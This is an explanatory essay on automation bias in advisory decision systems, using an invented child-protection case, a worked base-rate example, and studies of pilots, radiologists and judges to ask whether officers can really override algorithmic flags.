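# Can officers ignore an AI flag? Automation bias and human oversight in advisory decision systems

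## How an advisory system flags cases, and what an officer can do with a flag

Many public bodies use software to help choose whom to investigate, search, visit or refuse. An advisory system is software that scores, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Police forces use such systems to rate the risk that a suspect will reoffend, child-protection agencies to sort reports of neglect, and border police to pick out passengers for a search. A flag is an output that singles out one case for attention or action. Agencies that use flags generally say that an officer (any official who decides individual cases with the tool) has the final word and may disagree with the flag.

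In an invented case, a teacher phones a county child-protection office to report that a seven-year-old has come to school without lunch three times in two weeks. The officer on duty takes notes, judges that the school can deal with it, and marks the report for closure without a home visit. Before the file closes, software pulls the family's records from several databases and finds two earlier reports from the same address and a parent's stay in a drug clinic. It computes a high score and puts a red banner on the officer's screen with a request to review the case before closing it. She sees that the earlier reports concerned a half-brother who has since moved away and that the clinic stay was six years ago, so she still thinks a visit is unnecessary. But to dismiss the flag she has to type a reason, and her supervisor receives a weekly list of dismissed flags. With eleven other reports waiting,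 she orders the visit. Two colleagues go, find nothing wrong and close the case. Their visit goes on the family's record, where it may raise the score next time.

Nobody ordered the officer to follow the flag, and the agency can truthfully say that the decision was hers. That leaves open whether she could have dismissed the flag in practice, and whether anything would have made her look at the file again if the child really had been in danger and no banner had appeared.

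### Where the tool sits in the work

The same scoring software could have presented its scores to this officer in any of three ways. A score display puts a number beside the teacher's report while she is still reading it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the use of such scores by judges deciding on release before trial and by staff screening calls about child neglect. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a paper on decision support, researchers use the term "AI-first" for this order of work, in which the person receives a recommendation and then accepts it or doesn't. The officer may have no earlier judgement of her own to compare with the score, which would also leave anyone who later studies her decisions without one.

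With a ranked list, the software sorts the open reports by score, and officers visit the highest-scoring ones first. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, examines a similar system at borders. Algorithms use passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold, to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to some group of criminals. Police choose a threshold and may search the passengers above it. An officer can look at a selected passenger and think the selection absurd, but nothing on the screen prompts the officer to reconsider the passengers who weren't selected.

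The red banner is an example of the remaining design, an alert that appears after the officer has passed a case. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines a similar tool in breast screening, which marks areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) that a specialist may have overlooked. Under the screening procedure, the marks could lead a specialist to recall a woman for tests, but not to drop a recall already decided on. Because this kind of alert comes after the officer's first judgement, that judgement can be compared with the final one. The alert also suggests that the officer has missed something, which a score shown on every case does not.

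Some of these tools run on fixed rules. An agency might flag any family with two earlier reports in five years, and the officer can then see exactly why the banner appeared. Others are trained models, which derive their weights from statistical patterns in past cases and may be opaque even to specialists. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both as automation. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an output steers a decision because it frames the officer's choices and because it rests on earlier steps that the officer did not take, such as choosing which data to count. Neither effect requires machine learning. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software with no AI led to the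 wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Users accepted the software's output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

A hit is a flag on a case that has the feature the tool looks for, and a false alarm is a flag on a case without it. A miss is a case that has the feature but that the tool doesn't flag. Judging by one visit, the banner on the teacher's report was a false alarm. The agency can reduce misses by lowering the score at which the banner appears, but this will usually produce more false alarms, which take time to deal with. Alberdi and colleagues note that radiologists tend to want an explanation for every mark their tool makes, including the false ones.

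The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that really have the feature. Serious abuse is rare among phone calls about missing lunches, so even a small error rate on the many harmless calls can produce more flags than there are dangerous calls. A tool can therefore classify most cases correctly even though most of its flags are wrong. An officer who knows this has good reason to doubt flags in general, but she can't use it to work out which ones to doubt.

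The child-welfare tool that Green describes predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and COMPAS, a tool that American courts use, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. Removal is not the same as harm, and an arrest does not equal a crime, so an officer who disagrees with a score may be judging the risk of harm or crime rather than the outcome the tool was designed to predict.

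### Too much weight and too little

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy and the other evidence justify. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks and written scenarios, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong output despite evidence against it, or without checking that evidence. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the tool did not raise it. In the child-protection office, an officer makes a commission error if she accepts a banner's high risk rating although the file in front of her shows it to be mistaken. She makes an omission error if the teacher mentions bruises and she closes the file because no banner appeared.

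An officer may distrust flags after seeing many false ones, yet still feel reassured when none appears. In the mammography study, Alberdi and colleagues found that the tool could affect specialists' errors even when the specialists openly reported mistrusting it. Asking officers whether they trust a tool is therefore a weak way to find out how it affects their decisions.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also distinguish between a person who never looks at readily available evidence against the output (weak automation bias) and one who looks at it and defers to the output anyway (strong automation bias). They treat the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as misplaced trust. On their account, a person can show automation bias only when contrary evidence is within reach, and errors forced by an unreasonable workload may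 not count as automation bias.

The officer in the invented case is hard to place on this scheme. She looked at the evidence, judged the flag wrong and never changed her mind, but she ordered the visit because dismissing the flag was more trouble than following it. She gave the score no undue weight as evidence, so this isn't automation bias in the sense above. Yet in the office's statistics, her decision would look the same as that of a colleague who believed the banner. Training in how the tool fails might help the colleague but not her. Kahn and colleagues sort the influences on automation bias into the user, the technical design and the organisation, and her trouble plainly lies with the organisation.

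People can also err in the other direction. Algorithm aversion means giving an automated output less weight than its accuracy justifies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. So an officer who often rejects flags is not necessarily exercising good judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, uses a scheme with four outcomes for cases where a person's first judgement and the advice conflict:

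| First judgement | Advice | Person keeps the judgement | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

An override is any decision that departs from the tool's output, so both entries in the third column are overrides. Only the upper entry is a corrective override, meaning the tool was wrong. A total count of overrides includes both kinds.

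### What counts as ignoring a flag

The officer might never open the banner, if the software lets her close the file without doing so. She might open it, read the records and dismiss the flag. She might take a milder step, such as phoning the parents instead of sending two colleagues to the door. Or she might refer the case to her supervisor, who then decides. All four avoid the visit, at least for the moment, but they require different things of her and leave different records. Only dismissing the flag after reading the records puts her judgement on record against the tool's. The phone call may be recorded as an override or as compliance, depending on the form's design. The supervisor has more authority than the officer but may know less about the family.

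Some systems may not leave all these options open. Wagner asks whether a border officer who receives a hit from passenger data must investigate it as a tip or may disregard a traveller who seems to pose no threat. He writes that officers are free in theory to do as they like, but he thinks it highly unlikely that one would ignore a lead. One reason is that the police use the searches to test the system, so even a search that finds nothing yields useful data. If that is right, an officer who skips a search also deprives the test of data. Wagner bases this on conversations with people who know the field, not on a count of searches, so it is better evidence of how such pressure could arise than of how common it is.

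### Permission to override and the ability to do it

Policies that formally permit officers to overrule a flag are easy to find. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and 14 of them put their main emphasis on human discretion, including all ten on disputed American risk-assessment tools. The county behind the child-welfare tool states that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Officers also need the practical ability to use that permission on an ordinary working day, which takes time, information, authority and some protection from blame.

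Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out conditions for effective oversight. The person overseeing a system needs causal power (an available action that really changes the outcome), enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, and distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. The dismiss button in the child-protection office was real, but the form and the weekly list gave the officer a reason to prefer the visit, so the failure was closer to one of intention. Sterz and colleagues foresee that people who must file a report after an override may hold back if they expect to have no good explanation. The EDPS adds that people may also fear the consequences if the recommendation they rejected later turns out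 to have been correct.

Officers may have too little time to assess a flag. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. The figure describes ordinary passport checks, and Wagner infers that guards would hardly get much longer to assess a computer's output.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category. According to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and the form of the output made it hard to judge whether it suited the job seeker. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, even though the rules allowed advisers to make them.

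Wagner proposes seven signs that distinguish a real human decision from a rubber stamp: the time available, the person's qualifications, their liability, the support they get, how far they must adapt to the system, their access to information, and their authority to change the result. He adds that they should use that authority regularly. This requirement is doubtful, because a person who rarely disagrees with a very accurate tool may be doing the job well, and disagreeing with it every day may make the results worse. The other six signs concern working conditions, which an agency can check without knowing whether any particular flag was right.

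### What different kinds of evidence can answer

In a controlled experiment, researchers know the correct answer and can plant wrong flags or withhold right ones. This lets them count commission and omission errors, and compare people who have the tool with people who don't. Participants usually don't face a supervisor, a backlog or an inquiry if a child dies, so experiments are better at isolating how the tool's output affects judgement than at predicting how often real officers defer to it. Results from one setting are also a poor guide to others, because the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

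Field data on overrides come from officers working under the ordinary pressures of the job. The most common measure is the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that officers leave unchanged. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that studies measuring only agreement cannot show whether the person was right or how the advice affected them. The acceptance rate may be high because the tool is accurate, because officers are too timid to override it, or because they would have reached the same view alone. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need the judgements officers made before seeing the tool's output, or cases in which the researchers know the tool was wrong.

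Records of individual cases can show why an officer accepted a flag or trusted the absence of one, but investigators tend to open the files that ended badly, so the records are poor evidence of how often this happens. Manuals, screen designs and other internal documents show what extra steps an officer must take to disagree, such as completing a form or getting a second signature, but they don't record what officers then do. Legal tests set out what a court or regulator will accept as a human decision, but an agency may satisfy them on paper while its staff have no time to read the file. Trials of remedies come closest to showing what helps officers correct the system's errors, because they change one condition, such as asking for the officer's view before showing the score, and measure whether corrective overrides become more common.

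## Why a flag meant to catch missed cases is hard to dismiss

When an agency buys software to catch cases its officers miss, an officer who wants to dismiss a flag can't rely much on having seen nothing wrong with the case, because the agency bought the tool for exactly those cases. Checking the flag properly takes time. If she dismisses it and a child is later hurt, the warning will be on file, whereas hardly anyone traces a needless visit back to the officer who ordered it. In an office with a backlog and a supervisor who reviews dismissals, following flags can soon become the norm.

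These four steps, which concern information, attention, blame and routine, would together explain why officers might follow such flags even when most of the flags are wrong. But the evidence for them is uneven, and the step about attention could just as well explain why officers would ignore flags.

### A worked example

Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases, of which 200 are serious. Working alone, the officers find 120 of the serious cases and raise no false alarms, so they miss 80. The office then buys a tool that flags 60 of those 80, along with 490 of the 9,800 harmless cases (5%). Only 60 of these 550 flags (11%) are right, and all 550 are on cases an officer was ready to close.

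An officer who dismissed all 550 flags would be correct 89% of the time. This might still be a bad policy for her, because the two possible mistakes don't harm her equally. Let M be the harm to her from a miss she is blamed for, and N the harm to her from a needless intervention. Dismissing every flag would cause her a total harm of 60M, and acting on every flag would cause her 490N. Acting on them all is therefore better for her if M is more than 490/60, or about 8.2, times N.

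That assumes every miss comes to light. If only half of them do, the blame for each has to be twice as heavy, and the threshold rises to about 16. It also depends on the false-alarm rate:

| Share of harmless cases flagged | False alarms | Share of new flags that are right | Cost ratio above which acting on every flag is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 38% | 1.6 |
| 2% | 196 | 23% | 3.3 |
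| 5% | 490 | 11% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 980 | 6% | 16.3 |
| 20% | 1,960 | 3% | 32.7 |

The threshold rises in proportion to the false-alarm rate, so a worse tool makes dismissal more attractive. But even the bottom row may not be enough to change the officer's choice. A missed case can end a career, and if a needless visit has no downside for her, no false-alarm rate is high enough to make dismissing flags the better policy for her.

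M and N measure only the harm to the officer. A visit also burdens the family and the colleagues who carry it out. If the public would accept 50 needless visits to find one more child in serious danger, acting on every flag in the example is the right policy, and the officer's self-interest does no damage. Her self-interest becomes a problem when the public would accept only five, for instance because the intervention is an arrest or the removal of a child, but she still has reason to act as if the number were 50.

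### What "I see nothing here" is worth

In the example, an officer had seen nothing wrong in any of the 550 flagged cases, so that judgment can't help anyone tell the 60 serious ones from the 490 harmless ones. Of the 9,880 cases that officers passed, 80 were serious, or 0.8%. Among the flagged cases, the share is 11%, about thirteen times as high. Among the 9,330 cases without a flag, 20 were serious, or 0.2%.

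A second look is different because it can turn up a reason specific to this case. Suppose the officer rereads all the flagged files and finds an innocent explanation in 80% of the harmless ones but also, by mistake, in 20% of the serious ones. Of the 404 files with an explanation, 12 are serious; of the 146 without one, 48 are. Acting on the first group makes sense only if she considers a miss more than 33 times as bad as a needless intervention. For the second group, the threshold is about two. So the information step rules out dismissing a flag because of a first impression, but not because of a fact such as the half-brother having moved away.

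Real officers may be worse at this than the invented figures suggest. Green cites research on London police who checked matches from live facial recognition and judged them correct at three times the actual rate, even though they could compare the two faces themselves. He also cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. An officer who reopens a file because of a red banner may read it mainly for signs of danger, and so may be less likely to notice an innocent explanation.

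### Time and attention

If rereading a file takes 20 minutes, the 550 flagged files take about 183 hours, or roughly three hours for each serious case among them. The 9,330 unflagged files would take 3,110 hours, or more than 155 hours for each of the 20 serious cases among them. An officer who spot-checks 100 unflagged files will find no serious cases about four times out of five, and after a few such checks most officers would probably stop.

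Psychologists call the result complacency: a person monitors an automated system less closely than the situation requires. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental work and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They found that automation bias also affects experts and teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Researchers usually studied the two problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey put attention at the centre of both. If they are right, an officer can overlook a tool's mistakes because she is thinking about the eleven other reports, whatever she believes about how good the tool is.

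According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Clinicians reportedly defer most when the system labels a case normal. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that people with heavy workloads in high-consequence jobs often consciously decide to rely on a tool they know to be imperfect.

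A shortage of attention explains why officers would neglect unflagged cases better than it explains why they would obey flags. Officers short of attention tend to do whatever takes least effort, and with a flag that depends on how the agency has designed the screen. If dismissing the flag takes one click and ordering a visit takes a form, a tired officer will probably dismiss it. In the invented child-protection office, dismissing the flag was what required a form. A general explanation of why officers obey flags therefore needs some other reason that dismissal is the harder choice.

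### Who gets the blame

Some hospitals keep permanent records of AI findings on the images in their archives, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so anyone who later reviews a missed tumour there can see whether the software flagged it. Reviewers also know that the tumour was there. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, lay jurors can see it too, and then find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. A flag would have pointed out the abnormality to the specialist at the time.

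Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether jurors would hold a dismissed AI flag against a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented malpractice suits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used an AI system that either found or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned the system's error rates.

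In the brain-bleed suit, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI. The share was half when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI found it but the radiologist did not. A radiologist who overlooked a correct flag therefore fared worse than one without AI, as the blame step predicts.

In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Bernstein says that people who learn that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. An officer who could show that 89% of her tool's flags were false alarms would presumably have a better defence than one who couldn't, but she can show this only if the agency measures the false-alarm rate and shares it with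 her.

In a follow-up, the same team varied how the radiologist had worked. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the study used the same hypothetical case, in which the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly reported no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault after one reading of the scan, and 53% after two. AJMC (2026), a trade publication, cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts and that a second reading may not help when the AI has missed the abnormality. Still, the result suggests that an officer can gain some protection by rereading the file and recording that she did. But rereading takes time, which she lacks according to the attention step.

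A missed bleed is an error of perception, and jurors might judge a deliberate choice differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had American adults read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

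Accepting the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and rejecting it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting scored 5.09 and rejecting scored 4.55. Participants apparently gave credit both for following the AI and for giving the standard dose. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, and ended up with groups of quite different sizes (284 to 401), but they found the same pattern when they included everyone.

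In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and with German adults. They also recruited German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows how many points a doctor lost by rejecting the AI's advice instead of accepting it.

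| Experiment | Participants analysed | Points lost by rejecting standard advice | Points lost by rejecting nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobia and colleagues, US adults, 2020 | 1,356 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults, 2023 | 1,202 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, German adults, 2023 | 1,358 | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, German physicians, 2023–24 | 248 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

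All four groups penalised the doctor who rejected standard advice. In the three later samples, accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent. The penalty among American adults was much smaller in 2023 than in 2020.

Which column describes an officer who dismisses a flag depends on what her office treats as standard practice. If it normally closes reports about missing lunches, then closing this one is standard and the flag is the unusual advice, so she should have little to fear. But if the office's manual says that staff normally visit flagged families, then visiting is standard, and she is in the position of the doctor who rejected both the AI and ordinary care. An agency can therefore move its officers from one column to the other by rewriting a manual, without changing the software.

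Juries also rarely judge officials directly, and the wider public seems less concerned about whether an official followed the algorithm. In survey experiments with three samples of American adults, participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In the first two samples combined, a judge who had defied an algorithm's recommendation of jail got about 6% more blame than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had followed a recommendation of probation got about 9% more. That difference was not statistically significant, and in the third sample neither judge got significantly more blame than one who had decided alone. Participants who trusted experts most blamed the defiant judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. Many who blamed the obedient judge felt that judges should use their own judgement.

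This counts against the common idea that following an algorithm shields an official from public anger. It is less informative about the officer's choice, because every version of the story ended in a death. No participant read about a judge who jailed someone harmless. Such a story would be hard to write because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if free, which is also why needless interventions attract so little blame.

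Officials may in any case act on the blame they expect. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation to the judge. In marginal cases, recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 40%. Albright thinks this is probably because the recommendation gives judges "reputational cover" if the defendant is later arrested for violence. The survey experiments suggest that the public might still blame the judge, but a judge who expects to be protected will act on that expectation.

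### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even though that person had only limited control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

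Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, and a local journalist said twenty years later that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had left it alone. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the managers who had ignored a recurring clog for weeks, the designers of the control room, and the regulators who had let maintenance standards decline.

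The operators took the blame for overriding an automatic system, which is what the child-protection officer fears. But Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, where the safety driver faced possible criminal charges for failing to override. An officer could also be blamed for a wrongful arrest that began with a false flag, so the moral crumple zone is not in itself a reason to follow flags. It does help explain why an agency might be content to have officers oversee the system. Green argues that rules requiring human oversight move accountability from agency leaders, who decide how to use an algorithm, to frontline staff with relatively little power. Elish bases her argument on a few famous accidents, so it shows how an operator can end up with the blame but not how often this happens.

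### How following becomes the default

No one has to order officers to follow flags. In the invented office, the supervisor's weekly list contained only dismissed flags, so officers could be questioned about a dismissal but never about a visit. A new officer would notice this within a month or so. Once most of her colleagues follow flags, dismissing one also looks odd to outsiders. Tobia and colleagues asked participants what a reasonable physician could do and whether most physicians would have made the same decision, and both sets of answers showed the same pattern. They predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use spread. The smaller American penalty in 2023 gives that prediction no support so far, although two surveys three years apart are a weak test.

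A backlog pushes officers towards whatever is easiest in their own office, which may not be following the flag. If someone else carries out the visits, ordering one is the fastest way to clear a flag, so the backlog favours the tool, as is usually thought. But acting on every flag in the worked example would raise the number of interventions from 120 to 670. If the same staff have to make the visits, a second queue forms, and the supervisor who used to ask why officers had dismissed flags may start asking why they are sending people to so many harmless families.

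This may partly explain why professionals vary so much. A research summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that studies of risk tools often assume, without evidence, that people follow the tools uncritically. In practice, judges differ widely in how closely they follow the recommendations, and they do so inconsistently for different types of defendants. The summary stresses that organisations influence professionals' resistance to algorithms. Judges also have more independence than most officials, and few have a supervisor with a weekly list, so their freedom to disagree doesn't show that a junior immigration or child-protection officer has the same freedom.

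### Three replies

Deferring to a tool isn't a failing if the tool is better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those overrides were no better than random. Where that is true, pressure to follow the tool would improve decisions, whatever the motives behind it. The worked example leads to a similar conclusion if a missed case is more than 8.2 times as bad as a needless visit and the officer cannot tell the flags apart.

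The usual answer is that officers can tell serious cases from harmless ones because they know facts that the tool lacks. Bail judges also had such facts, at least in principle, and most of them gained nothing from using their discretion. It would be a mistake to generalise from them, though. Green, who is sceptical about human oversight in general, mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare hotline staff overrode many of their tool's errors. A screener who has just spoken to a teacher may know something specific about the child. In the example, the value of her judgement depends on how much more often her reasons for dismissing flags turn up in harmless cases than in serious ones. An agency could measure this by following up a sample of dismissed flags, although it would have to look into cases that its officers wanted to close.

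The third reply is that alert fatigue would make flags easy to ignore, because people who see too many false alerts start dismissing them without reading them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, which fits with algorithm aversion. It also cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than 70 to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than having no aid.

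Across all the cases that officers had passed, the tool in the example is right 95% of the time, which is well above that level. But officers notice only its flags, which are wrong eight or nine times out of ten, and not the 9,310 harmless cases it correctly left alone. The flag is useful if it makes officers take a second look at a case, but they may learn to respond without doing so. If dismissing a flag is quick and nobody checks, they will probably learn to click it away, dismissing the 60 serious cases along with the 490 harmless ones. If every dismissal requires a written reason and may come up at an inquiry, they may instead learn to order the visit without reading the file.

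## Controlled experiments with pilots, radiologists, civil servants and cadets

An officer who dismisses every flag and one who obeys every flag may both look diligent until the tool makes a mistake. Experimenters can make the tool err deliberately, and psychologists were doing this with pilots by the early 1990s. Results since then range from nearly everyone obeying a false alarm to experienced specialists ignoring one.

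### Pilots and engine fires

In *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani had pilots deal with an engine fire in a flight simulator. Some used a traditional checklist, and others used an automated one that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist followed this advice, even though cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of those with the traditional checklist, 25% also shut down the wrong engine, so the instruments were evidently hard to read under pressure. The automated advice therefore explains about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

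Mosier, Skitka and Heers later tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today (2000), a trade magazine, describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of the Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of an engine fire.

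This is close to total obedience, but it may have been reasonable. A 747 can fly on three engines, so a needless shutdown is much less dangerous than ignoring a real fire, and the pilots may have reasoned as the child-protection officer did about needless visits. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt could also explain it, since a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has missed something, not that the computer has failed. An officer would have even more reason to assume this, because her agency bought the tool to catch what she misses.

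When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" signs of trouble that had not been there. An officer who writes on a form that she followed a flag because of other worrying details in the file may therefore sincerely believe it, but the form is weak evidence that she found those details before she decided.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and careful people may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable.

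### Students watching gauges

The engine fires tested for commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) also measured omission errors. Its 80 student participants did a simplified flight task on a computer, which included watching gauges and responding when a reading went out of range. Some had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. On a few events, the aid stayed silent or gave a wrong instruction.

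Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. There is no comparable figure for the group without the aid, because it received no instructions.

The omission result is more troubling for an agency. Students without the aid spotted the events easily, so those with it must have been able to do the same but largely stopped looking. Skitka adds in her NASA report that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Students with the aid therefore did slightly better on the common events and much worse on the rare ones it missed.

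An officer's position is harder than theirs in one respect, because an unflagged file has no gauge that is always right. She would have to notice the bruises in the teacher's account and judge what they mean.

Some people make commission errors because they don't check, and others because they see the contrary evidence and discount it. Experiments with automated aids suggest that people can also look at a contrary reading without taking it in. If so, a log showing that an officer opened the family's records before ordering a visit doesn't prove that she considered what was in them.

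### Breast screening with early computer aids

Breast screening most closely resembles the work of officers using a tool that flags cases they might miss. Specialists read many mammograms, few of which show cancer. In 2004 Alberdi and colleagues published a test of an early tool for marking suspicious areas. Twenty specialists with access to the tool's output read mammograms from 60 women, half of whom had cancer, and decided which women to recall for tests. Another 19 judged the same cases without it. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool had failed on half the cancers, an unusually large share.

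The specialists who had the tool found fewer cancers overall. The difference was greatest for cancers where the tool had marked nothing. Specialists with the tool recalled 21% of those cancers, and specialists without it recalled 46%. Where the tool had marked the wrong place, those with it recalled 53% and those without it 66%.

Specialists were not supposed to count a missing mark against a recall, so missing marks should have done no harm if everyone had first done a full reading on their own. Most likely, some specialists searched less thoroughly or took a missing mark as reassurance. The two groups were small and contained different people, so part of the gap may reflect differences between their members.

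### Radiologists given wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of an aid that suggests a rating instead of showing a mark. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the findings are. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines the study's accuracy figures with group sizes from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

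| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still got most of those cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high, which resemble false flags, much more than either of the other groups did.

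The fall in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from about 80% to 20% overstates the effect of bad AI advice, although it is often quoted as a measure of it. It compares cases where the suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, and right suggestions presumably helped. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. The study doesn't show how much of the 60-point gap came from each.

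A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always change the patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, grouped the ratings by the care that would follow, so confusing two benign categories didn't count as an error. That seems a better measure of harm. But the study counted every answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, and some trainees might have made the same mistake without the AI.

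*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system in the mammography study was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. The system's error rate of 12 in 40 was also far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept. Radiologists might do worse in practice with a more accurate system, because people who see fewer mistakes have less reason to stay alert.

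*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides a cleaner test of false flags. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some scans had false marks on harmless variations in the arteries that resemble an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

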